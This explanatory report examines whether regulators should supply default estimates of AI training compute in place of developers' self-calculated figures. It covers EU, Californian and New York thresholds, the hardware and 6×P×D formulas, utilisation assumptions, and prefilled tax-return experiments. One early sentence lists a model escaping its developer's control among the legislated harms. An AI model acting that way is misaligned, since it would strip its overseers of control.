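# Default estimates versus self-declared figures for AI training compute and capability

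## What is declared about AI training, and what a default would replace

Laws in the European Union, California and New York attach duties to an AI model according to the amount of computation used to train it. The authorities rely on the developer to work out that amount from its own records. The developer then either reports it or, where the law doesn't require a number, uses it privately to decide whether the law applies. A regulator could take over part of this work by supplying a default estimate, a figure that it sets in advance and that stands unless the developer replaces it. Tax offices do something similar when they send out a return with the taxpayer's wages already filled in. Whether defaults would make declared figures for AI training more accurate or more numerous depends a good deal on what developers have to declare today.

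### Training compute and capability

To train a model, a developer runs it over a very large amount of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures how fast a chip performs these operations.

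To give a sense of scale, suppose a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros). Ten thousand such chips at full speed would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law. In practice, chips average less than full speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a training run achieves is called its utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the same job would take a little over three weeks.

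Legislators are worried about capability, meaning what a model can do, as measured by tests or observed in use. The harms named in the Californian and New York laws include expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and a model escaping its developer's control. Training compute is harmless in itself, but the laws count it because it is a sign of capability that a developer can quantify early and fairly easily.

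The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute because the Commission considered it unfeasible to list the abilities that a general-purpose model must have. Compute combines model size and the quantity of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know roughly how much compute a large run will take before there is a finished model to test, because they have to plan the run and reserve chips for it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are easier for regulators to detect than a new algorithm or dataset because they need physical infrastructure and a great deal of electricity.

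The Commission describes compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In one of its examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech, even though this is ten times the compute at which the Commission ordinarily treats a language model as general-purpose.

### Who must declare what

Of the three duties, only the European one plainly requires a number. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects the developer to estimate the total before the main training run starts, and the two weeks begin if the estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise, the developer must keep tracking actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, because the total is cumulative and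 the Commission treats later development by the same company as work on the same model. The notification gives the amount to two significant figures, for instance 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations made where precise information was missing.

The declared figure may well be a forecast, because the duty to notify can arise before training has finished. The two-significant-figure rule covers only rounding, so the estimate can still be badly wrong. A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 has no figure to notify. If the Commission receives no notification, the model may be small, the developer may have miscalculated, or the developer may have broken the law. If the Commission discovers a failure to notify, it can classify the model itself and fine the developer.

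A lower threshold is 10^23 FLOP. Above it, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, ordinarily counts as general-purpose, and its developer has lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a public summary of the training content. Developers judge for themselves whether they have crossed this threshold. Many more developers are at this level, and the Commission says it wants conditions that are simple to check.

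The guidelines do not bind developers, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. There is also no formal technical standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The guidelines' annex, which gives two approaches to estimating compute, is therefore the closest thing to an official European method.

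For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duty to notify. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and range from requesting information to imposing fines and withdrawing a model from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A week before these powers began, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force. It gave organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems, but it did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

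The American laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. A model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would therefore trigger a notification under the EU rules but nothing under the California or New York law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds the two statutes almost identical in scope. Both count the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other modifications, and both reserve their heavier duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's published text counts "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the European threshold counts only floating-point operations. A developer that did part of its training in integer arithmetic could therefore get different totals under the two laws.

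Neither definition, as Gluck presents it, includes a method for calculating training compute, and the filings Gluck describes do not include the figure. A Californian developer must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, and summaries of risk assessments. In New York, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement covering its identity, offices, owners and contact people. The state office that receives the statement could ask for compute as well, since under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* the filing must contain "all the information required by the office". As the statutes are written, though, an American developer declares its compute mostly by implication. When it registers or publishes the required documents, it concedes that one of its models is over the threshold.

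California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act this year to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must register by the same day through a portal that the state opened on 10 November, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. A comparable Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. The definitions may still change. California's Department of Technology may recommend new ones to the legislature before 1 January 2027, but it cannot adopt them itself. New York's regulators can make rules directly, so New York could probably introduce a default by regulation.

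All of this depends on developers reporting accurately. In April 2026 Ansari surveyed the compute rules of the European Union, the United States (an executive order that the Trump administration had revoked in January 2025) and the United Kingdom, and found a common "reliance on self-reported compute figures". None of the three had an independent technical means of checking that a reported amount was accurate, that a developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs, or that nobody had evaded a threshold, for example by splitting a run across reporting boundaries or by distillation (training one model on the output of another).

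The finding fits the European case best. The British arrangement is a voluntary programme of model testing, so there is less reporting to verify. The revoked American order also required cloud providers to report, which at least brought in a second party. The survey does not cover California or New York. Others share the worry about Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on self-declarations. The signatories asked for the capacity to verify claims about compute use. A default could help with inaccurate figures, but it is hard to see how it could reveal a training run that nobody declared.

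### Five kinds of default

A developer that adopts a default still files a self-declared figure, because it submits the figure as its own. "Self-calculated" is a narrower term for figures the filer worked out from its own records. "Self-reported" in Ansari's sense covers both, and the difference is easy to miss once a number is on a form. The word "default" also covers several devices that work in different ways.

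A default input is an assumed value for one term of a calculation. For example, a route planner predicts walking time from the real distance and an assumed speed, perhaps five kilometres an hour, rather than the walker's own speed. In compute reporting, the obvious term to assume is utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. A developer that knows how many chips it ran, and for how long, could assume 50% utilisation instead of measuring it. The result would look exactly like a self-calculated figure unless the developer disclosed the assumption, which is one good reason for the European requirement to describe the method.

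With a lookup table, the filer reads an estimated amount from a published table instead of calculating one. For example, a regulator could publish typical training compute by model size, or by cluster size and running time. All filers in the same row would get the same estimate, whatever their other differences.

A prefilled figure is a value the authority has already entered on the filer's form, like the wages on the tax return. Prefilling requires far more of the authority than a table does, because the authority must already have information about that filer. Tax offices know wages because employers report them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a third-party record, such as a cloud provider's record of the chips it rented out, but there is no such record for a developer that trains on its own chips.

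Some defaults, called fallback values, apply only when the real figure is unknown or unverified. For example, a driver who loses a car park ticket pays for the whole day. The charge is deliberately more than most drivers would owe, to give them a reason to look after their tickets. A regulator can similarly add a percentage, called a mark-up, to the default so that filers prefer to report measured values.

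A presumption is a legal rule for inferring one fact from another unless the affected party disproves the inference. For example, a court may presume that a properly posted letter arrived unless the addressee shows that it did not. European law already presumes that an AI model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", though the developer may try to rebut this. The presumption takes the compute figure as given rather than supplying one. If that figure were itself a default, the legal conclusion would rest on an assumption, and a developer contesting it might have to dispute both the figure and the inference about capability.

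### Filing, accuracy and cost

A regulator might want a default for any of three reasons: to get a figure filed, to get an accurate figure, or to reduce the work of filing. These aims can conflict. A lookup table saves work and may bring in more filings, but it can make the figures less accurate for any model that is unlike the typical one. A fallback value with a heavy mark-up has nearly the opposite effect, since it pushes filers to measure, which takes more work. A prefilled figure may serve all three aims if it is correct, but if it is wrong, the filer has to notice the error and be willing to fix it.

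The aims of a default also carry different weight at different thresholds in the law. Near 10^25 FLOP, saving developers the cost of an estimate is probably the weakest argument for a default. A company that can afford such a run has engineers who scheduled the chips, and the Commission already considers the estimate reasonably straightforward. At 10^23 FLOP there are more developers, including smaller ones, and a table showing roughly where they stand might help them. A default would do less to get figures filed in Europe, because a regulator cannot send a prefilled form for a model it has never heard of. In the American states, a form would first need a field for the figure.

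The evidence on how defaults affect declared figures comes from other reporting systems, mainly income tax and carbon reporting. It is useful, but two differences between those systems and AI reporting are reasons for caution in applying it to AI.

One difference from income tax is who files. Millions of people file tax returns, and many find them confusing and are glad to be given a number they can accept. The developers of the largest models are few, wealthy and expert, and each knows more about its own training run than the regulator does. They are unlikely to learn anything about their compute from a default, but it might still change what they report, by giving them a respectable alternative to a number they would rather not give.

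Within a tax band, a small error in declared income produces a small error in tax, but compute duties apply in full once a model crosses a threshold. In Europe that threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If a model took 4×10^25 FLOP to train, a default that is wrong by a tenth doesn't change the developer's obligations. If it took 1.05×10^25, a default that is a tenth too low gives about 0.95×10^25, and a developer that accepts it has no duty to notify the Commission. A default could therefore be accurate on average and still put models near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

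## How a training compute figure is calculated, and where defaults already enter

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the chips and the other on the model. In both, the developer multiplies a few quantities together instead of counting operations as they happen. A 20% error in any one quantity therefore produces a 20% error in the result. Developers may use a different method if they document their assumptions and the uncertainties.

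The annex still dates from July 2025. The European Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no later version. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion, so these dates are probably errors rather than evidence of a revision. The 10^25 threshold is also unchanged. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

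### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation. A developer with several types of chip uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

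N and L should be easy to find in the cluster's records or on the cloud provider's bill. H comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, but a chip has more than one peak speed, because it works faster on less precise numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the peak of Nvidia's H100 chip at close to 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and about twice that for 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit and entered the right utilisation but the 16-bit peak would therefore declare about half the true amount.

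Sometimes a developer runs work in several number formats on the same chips and cannot tell how much of the activity used each one. In this case, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format throughout, which gives the highest peak speed. This default is deliberately high, and they accept that it may overestimate the total.

Utilisation is the hardest term to determine because no data sheet lists it. Erben and colleagues, citing work from 2022, give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large training runs spread over many chips. Even within the narrower range, one developer could arrive at a total two-thirds higher than another with an identical cluster and schedule.

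### Counting from the model

The Commission calls its other method architecture-based. In general terms, the developer multiplies the number of passes the model makes through its training examples by the number of operations in each pass. For many large language models this reduces to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. The six comes from adding up the work on a single token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more.

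One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3×10^23 FLOP. The number of training tokens, D, has to include repeated passes over the same data. In another example, the developer had only 61 billion tokens of data but trained on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. If the developer had entered the size of its dataset instead, the estimate would have been 164 times too low.

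The formula contains no utilisation term, which makes it convenient for forecasts. A developer that has chosen its model size and the amount of data can calculate the total before training starts, as long as training then goes to plan.

The six is an assumed value too, although people rarely treat it as one. It suits models that apply all their parameters to every token; for models that use only some of them, P has to be smaller. It also leaves out the extra computation needed to relate the tokens in a long passage to one another. The Commission therefore reserves the formula for models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens they take in at once, a condition that large language models easily meet. Erben and colleagues tested the formula on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It gave 3.8×10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation that allowed for long passages gave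 4.06×10^25. The gap of about 6% is small enough to ignore in most cases.

### The 30% margin

The Commission requires a developer's figure to be, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, counting all sources of error together. It allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example when the developer makes the estimate before training is complete.

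A declared figure of 1.0×10^25 FLOP may therefore stand for anything from 7×10^24 to 1.3×10^25. This matters most just below the threshold, where a developer that estimates 8×10^24 has nothing to notify, although its true total could be as high as 1.04×10^25 within the margin. Any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 could have a true total on the other side of the threshold.

The margin also depends on what the developer believes. If a figure later proves to be off by 50%, the developer may still have followed the guidelines if it had good reason for its estimate at the time. The documented assumptions would be the main evidence that the estimate was reasonable.

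### What an assumed utilisation can decide

The annex ends with compute estimates for eight unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters, which the Commission used to justify the 10^23 threshold. For six of them, the Commission multiplied parameters by tokens. For the other two, it had chip-hours from each model's published documentation but no utilisation figure, so it assumed 50% for both and did not explain the choice.

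One of the two is a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. The Commission estimates 6.5×10^23 FLOP, and the model would be well above 10^23 even at 20% utilisation, so the assumption makes no practical difference. The other is an image generator that took 200,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, with an assumed peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation this comes to 1.08×10^23, which the Commission rounds to 10^23, but at 40% it would be 8.6×10^22. A default input therefore had a minor influence on the evidence for the threshold itself. The influence was minor because six of the other seven models are above 10^23 anyway.

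The same assumption can matter a great deal near 10^25 FLOP, where the heavier duties start. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 25 days. Each has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at full speed the cluster would perform 2.14×10^25 operations. At 50% utilisation the total is 1.07×10^25, and the developer must notify the Commission. At 40% it is 8.5×10^24 and at 30% it is 6.4×10^24, so no notification is required. The total reaches 10^25 at just under 47% utilisation, which is within the range that Epoch AI considers typical.

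A default of 50% utilisation would be fairly strict. It is at the top of Epoch AI's range, so most developers that used it would overstate their compute. A developer whose real utilisation was 40% would declare 25% too much, and if that took it over the threshold, it would have a good reason to measure its actual utilisation. The assumption therefore works like a mark-up, whether or not the Commission intended it to. It would also satisfy the 30% rule in most cases. If every other term is correct, an estimate based on 50% is within the margin as long as real utilisation is between 35% and 65%. For the least efficient runs, the estimate would be outside the margin and could overstate the total by two-thirds or more.

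The Commission uses 50% only in worked examples and has not offered it to developers as an official default. But because developers may choose their own method, it would be awkward for the Commission to reject a filing that made the same assumption. A developer could just as reasonably assume 40% and cite the published ranges. In the example above, that choice would remove the need to notify. An official value would stop developers from picking whichever reasonable assumption suited them, but it would be wrong by some amount for nearly all of them.

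A large developer may not need an assumed utilisation once a run has finished. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to carefully track its compute spending and the efficiency it achieves, because the sums are so large. Before the run, though, every developer has to forecast utilisation, and the Commission expects the first estimate at that stage. A default input would be most useful then, and the measured value would replace it as training proceeds.

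### The fallback for modified models

The guidelines also contain a true fallback value for firms that modify another developer's model. These firms take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case, beyond the reach of most fine-tuning. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification, with the same data, takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed limit, the same change could trigger the duties on a large model but not on a small one.

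The modifying firm needs to know the original model's training compute, which the original developer may never have disclosed. If the firm cannot reasonably be expected to know the amount and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead of a third of the true figure. For models that the Commission classes as posing systemic risk, which include those presumed to have high-impact capabilities, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

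If the original model was trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, a firm that knows this can use up to 1.7×10^25 FLOP to modify it before the duties apply. A firm that doesn't know can use only 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a fifth as much. If it uses 5×10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the original compute, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission, while a competitor that knows the original figure can do the same work without that duty. The lower limit applies because the firm lacks a figure that the original developer has.

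The penalty grows with the original model's training compute, because the fallback is fixed. It can be much harsher in the lower class, where an ordinary general-purpose model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP has a true trigger of 3×10^24, or 90 times the fallback. The fallback can also be too lenient, because the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25. If such a model took 4×10^24 FLOP to train, the true trigger would be 1.3×10^24, but a firm that didn't know the training figure could use 2.5 times that amount before it had any duties.

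The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Commission's consultation draft used a third of 10^25 FLOP as the ordinary test for modifying models with systemic risk. At the time, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, assumed that no existing modification was large enough to meet this test. The final guidelines replaced it with the relative test and kept the fixed number as the fallback. In them, the Commission still expects few modifications to qualify for now, so there is little experience of how firms respond. The rule gives firms a strong incentive to obtain or estimate the real figure, because they can use the fallback only when estimation is impossible.

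### Estimating without the developer's records

An outsider estimating a model's training compute has to assume values for much more than utilisation. Epoch AI, which routinely makes such estimates for its database, records the developer's own figure if one has been published. Otherwise it uses the same two approaches as the Commission. It prefers to count operations from the model's design and data when it has enough information, because the hardware approach usually requires a guess at utilisation.

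Developers often leave out basic details. If a developer has not named its chips, Epoch AI may infer them from the institution and the year, for instance by assuming that Google used its own chips of that generation. It assumes the number format that was common at the time and bases utilisation on comparable models. In one of its worked examples, the developer of the image model ImageGPT disclosed only that training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, because the developer was a major company working in 2020, which gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. It then assumed 30% utilisation, which gave a total of 8.1×10^21 FLOP. Assuming 50% would have given 1.35×10^22.

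When almost no technical information about a model is available, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its test scores. It collects models with known compute, fits a curve to their scores on each of many tests, and uses the curves to estimate how much compute a model with the observed scores would probably have needed. It advises against using these estimates to study how compute affects test performance, since that would be circular.

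Epoch AI then grades each entry by how far off it could be, using bounds meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate that assumes only the utilisation still counts as confident. An estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one chip for a week, is less certain because the number format and chip settings are unknown and could change the answer fourfold. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The published grade also covers parameter count and dataset size and reflects the least certain of the three, so it may understate how certain the compute estimate is.

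With bounds this wide, most such estimates are unusable near a legal threshold. A "confident" estimate of 10^25 FLOP runs from 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25. That range is acceptable for research into how AI training has grown over many orders of magnitude, which is a main use of the database. A regulator that tried to prefill a developer's form from public information would be missing the same details as Epoch AI, and its figure could easily be less accurate than the developer's own rough calculation.

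### How closely the two methods agree

Nobody has an exact count to check a developer's estimate against, so the best available test is whether the two methods give similar answers for the same model. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They were strongly correlated (an R² of 0.897, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so models with high estimates by one method generally had high estimates by the other.

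If each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, none can be below 1, so a standard deviation of 0.68 around the average of 1.4 implies that some pairs of estimates were much further apart than the average. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of 2 when some of the information was guessed.

Their remedy is to report the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product. This treats both methods alike and suits quantities that differ by ratios, as compute estimates do. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is about 1.18 times the mean. A developer with this typical gap could declare the geometric mean and have both estimates within the Commission's 30% margin. If it declared the lower estimate, the higher one would be 40% above it, outside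 the margin.

The improvement is partly an illusion, however, because a number halfway between two estimates is always closer to each of them than they are to each other, but it isn't necessarily closer to the truth. If the developer has left part of the training out of both calculations, the average will leave it out too. The study is also inconsistent about which average to use, since its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower estimate. The difference is usually tiny, but for estimates of 8.5×10^24 and 1.19×10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is just over the threshold and the harmonic mean is just under it.

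Close agreement between the two methods can also mislead. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens a cluster processes per second divided by the number it could process at peak speed. A developer finds that maximum by dividing the cluster's peak speed by the operations needed per token, normally 6 × P. When the developer puts the resulting utilisation into the hardware formula, the chip numbers and peak speeds cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D. The two methods then give the same answer by construction, including any mistake in the parameter count. Proposals to file both figures are meant to let the methods check each other, which requires a utilisation figure from another source.

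Erben and colleagues play down these errors because compute thresholds are set in steps of ten, so reporting a run of 2×10^25 FLOP as 4×10^25 hardly matters. That is fair for a model well over the threshold, but not for one close to it. They do stress that both methods give "only an approximation" of the compute a developer used, and they suggest that regulators allow for a margin of error.

Self-calculation is therefore an inexact standard of comparison. The 23 pairs come from public disclosures, and developers with full logs may well do better, but the figures in each pair differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which suggests that errors of 20% or 30% are common even when the inputs are known. Replacing a real utilisation of 40% with a default of 50% adds an error of 25%, which is about the same size. For a run between roughly 8×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP, even a careful self-calculated figure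 may not show whether the developer has crossed the threshold, and a default input would decide the matter only because people had agreed to use it.

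## Prefilled tax returns: what correct and incorrect figures do to compliance

Whether a default such as 50% utilisation would improve declared figures depends partly on what filers do when the default is wrong. The best evidence comes from income tax returns that the tax authority has partly filled in. Correct prefilled figures seem to improve compliance a little. Figures that are too low reduce it by more, and one safeguard against overwriting them made compliance worse. Nearly all the evidence comes from individuals with small sums at stake, so it applies only partly to AI developers.

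### How a prefilled figure changes a declaration

The obvious effect is to save effort. Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2016), in *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance*, set out a simple model of what follows from this. A taxpayer who may leave a prefilled return alone if its income figures are right will amend it only if

b₁ + b₂ + … > K

where each b is the net benefit of reporting one item, and K is the fixed cost of dealing with the return at all, such as reading the instructions. For a legitimate deduction, b is the tax saved minus the trouble of working out the amount. Only items that the taxpayer knows about enter the sum.

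Suppose K, the effort of completing or changing a return, is worth €50 of someone's time, and they could gain €30 by claiming travel costs. They have to make that effort to file a blank return, so they may as well claim. If the return is prefilled, they are better off leaving it alone and giving up the €30. They may also never read the instructions that mention travel costs. Prefilling therefore leads people to report more of the amounts the authority has already entered, which take no effort to report, and less of those it has left out.

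A prefilled form also shows the taxpayer what the authority knows. Bruner, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Tax Reporting Behavior*, point out that this could either raise or lower compliance. Someone whose wages are already on the form may assume that the authority knows about their other income too and declare it, or may conclude that it knows only what it has entered and leave the rest out.

The third effect is on how wrong it feels to underreport income. A person who wants to hide income has to type a false number on a blank form, but only has to leave the figure unchanged if the authority has entered one that is too low. *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2017) cites psychological research which found that people judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to act with the same result, and that they cheat more readily when it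 takes no action. Legally, the taxpayer is responsible for the whole return in both cases. A correct figure should have the opposite effect, because the taxpayer would have to delete a true number to lie.

Taxpayers have a stronger financial incentive to correct prefilled errors that overstate their tax than errors that understate it. If the chance of an audit is p and the fine is a fraction β of the unpaid tax, each £1 left unpaid costs p(1 + β) pounds on average. With a 10% chance of an audit and a 50% fine, that is £0.15. Correcting a £1 overstatement saves the full £1, while correcting a £1 understatement costs £1 and avoids an expected loss of £0.15, so a purely self-interested taxpayer would correct only the overstatement.

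### Right and wrong figures on a UK tax form

Fonseca and Grimshaw's experiment is the most detailed test of these effects. In early 2015, 554 UK taxpayers, about a third of them self-employed, completed an online tax return for a fictitious person. Each participant had a profile listing two payments for self-employed work (25,200 and 27,100 in the experiment's currency), 20,000 in rental income, and some expenses. Their pay was this income minus 40% tax, and minus a fine of half the unpaid tax if an audit caught them. The chance of an audit never exceeded 10%, so cheating paid on average. A participant could gain at most £13.56 from it.

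Seven groups each received a different form. One form was blank, and on the others the researchers had filled in only the self-employment income. The correct total was 52,300. The low figure, 25,200, left out one of the payments, and the high figure, 77,500, counted one of them twice. Three groups saw the low figure together with a lock or a message.

| Self-employment income on the form | Fully correct returns | Average taxable amount declared |
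|---|---|---|
| Blank | 68% | 58,629 |
| Correct | 73% | 61,936 |
| Too high | 39% | 67,711 |
| Too low | 46% | 49,456 |
| Too low, field locked | 30% | 44,547 |
| Too low, permanent message | 46% | 52,190 |
| Too low, responsive message | 57% | 55,660 |

The percentages follow from the regression coefficients that Fonseca and Grimshaw published, and they cover only the entries that the researchers could check.

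When the prefilled figure was correct, 99% of people entered the right self-employment income, compared with 75% on the blank form. The share of fully correct returns rose much less, from 68% to 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average amount declared rose by about 6%, a statistically significant increase. People who wanted to cheat could still do so in the other fields, but they seem to have cheated by less.

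*Does using behavioural prompts in pre-populated tax forms affect compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports in its abstract that correct prefilling had no effect, but reports an improvement in its introduction. The published version found a modest increase in the amount declared. Neither version found a significant rise in the number of fully honest people.

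The low figure reduced the average amount declared by 16% compared with the blank form. Of the 43 people who were given the low figure and declared too little, 27 left it in place and 16 changed it. On average, the 27 took about as long as honest people did on the blank and correct forms. People who cheated on the blank form took about 90 seconds longer than honest people. Fifteen of the 27 were honest in every other field and probably accepted the number without much thought. The other 12 also cheated elsewhere on the form.

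Fonseca and Grimshaw conclude that most of the under-declaring was deliberate. That is true of the total, but much of the deliberate cheating would probably have happened anyway, because 28% of people under-declared on the blank form. The share was a little over half among people given the low figure. The 15 passive people made up roughly 18% of that group, so they could account for most of the increase.

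At least 28 people, about a third of the group given the high figure, also accepted it, which cost them around £5 each. This group declared more on average than any other, but much of the increase came from people declaring income they didn't have.

Prefilling did not save time on average, perhaps because the form had only four fields. The errors were also very large, with the low figure leaving out more than half of the self-employment income, and participants had the correct amounts in front of them. A default of 40% utilisation for a training run that achieved 50% would be too low by a fifth, which is harder to spot and easier to defend than the errors in the experiment.

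Van Dijk, Goslinga and colleagues (2020), in *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, ran a similar comparison and got a clearer result for correct figures. Compliance was highest on correctly prefilled returns, followed by blank returns, then those that overestimated the tax owed, and lowest on those that underestimated it. In both studies, a low figure led to lower compliance than a blank field. Their results differ on whether a correct figure makes people more honest overall or mainly makes the field it fills accurate.

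### Locks, confirmation boxes and messages

A tax authority might make prefilled figures harder to change to stop people from overwriting correct ones. In the UK experiment, one group had to tick a box to unlock the prefilled field and tick it again to confirm the new value. Because the prefilled figure was too low, the lock mostly hindered honest people, who took almost a minute longer than those without it. The share of fully correct returns dropped from 46% to 30%. In the earlier version, Fonseca and Grimshaw report that about a third of people kept the low figure when they could edit it freely, compared with almost half when it was locked. A lock therefore makes sense only if the authority is very confident that its figure is correct.

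The researchers also tested a message saying that most people in the same circumstances entered more than 40,000 and that lower values were more likely to lead to an audit. When the message was always on screen, it had no significant effect. When it appeared only after someone had entered less than 40,000, the average amount declared rose from 49,456 to 55,660. The share of fully correct returns also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. The message combined a social norm with a threat of an audit, so it is unclear which of the two raised the amounts declared.

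Even the responsive message only brought declarations back to about the level of the blank form. A tax authority with such poor information could have done as well by leaving the field empty, without slowing down honest people, who took 45 seconds longer when the message was in use.

Van Dijk and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard, asking some participants to confirm that each amount was accurate. NIAS, a Dutch research institute, summarizes the study in *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* and reports that confirmation improved compliance only on returns that overestimated the tax, where the errors would have cost participants money. Confirmation did not help with underestimates, which are the errors an authority most needs people to correct.

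### Estimates for amounts that nobody has documented

Most prefilled tax returns are partial because a tax authority rarely has information about all of a person's income. Bruner and colleagues simulated partial returns in a laboratory experiment with 20 paid rounds. Participants entered a deduction, "off the record" income, and "on the record" income, which the authority always checked. Some forms came with the on-the-record income and the standard deduction filled in, and the deduction had a 25% chance of being wrong. Off-the-record income was never prefilled. If an audit found unpaid tax, the penalty was 300%.

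Bruner and colleagues found that people understated their tax more when the form was prefilled, and also when more of their income was unrecorded. Fonseca and Grimshaw describe this as an effect of forms that imply too little tax, but Bruner and colleagues drew their conclusion about prefilling in general. If they are right, a form with accurate but incomplete figures can still reduce compliance by showing people which amounts the authority doesn't know about.

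An authority could instead fill the gap with an estimate. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* (Doxey, Lawson and Stinson, 2021) reports two online experiments on this, based on a US Senate proposal. Prefilled returns that left out undocumented income, such as cash tips, lowered compliance compared with returns people completed themselves. When the prefilled return included an estimate of that income, compliance was higher than on self-completed returns.

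Prefilling an estimate of tips is the nearest tax equivalent to a default for training compute, because the authority supplies a number for something it has no record of. A prefilled return that omits tips works like a default of zero, so the taxpayer can cheat by doing nothing. If the return includes an estimate, anyone who wants to declare less has to enter a lower number. The estimate also suggests that the authority expects some tip income.

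The result seems to conflict with Fonseca and Grimshaw's advice to prefill only fields where the authority has extremely reliable information. Both could be right if the direction of the error matters more than its size. Their low figure let people under-declare by leaving it unchanged, which a reasonably high estimate would prevent. But a high estimate also led about a third of one UK group to overpay, so it works best with filers who check the figure.

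### Prefilled returns in Finland and Denmark

The better evidence on whether prefilling gets more figures filed comes from real changes in tax systems, because experiments with invented incomes show little about it. In the mid-1990s, Finland sent partly prefilled returns to some taxpayers while others still had to complete a full return. Kotakorpi and Laamanen used the rules that determined who got the prefilled returns to estimate the effect of the new form itself.

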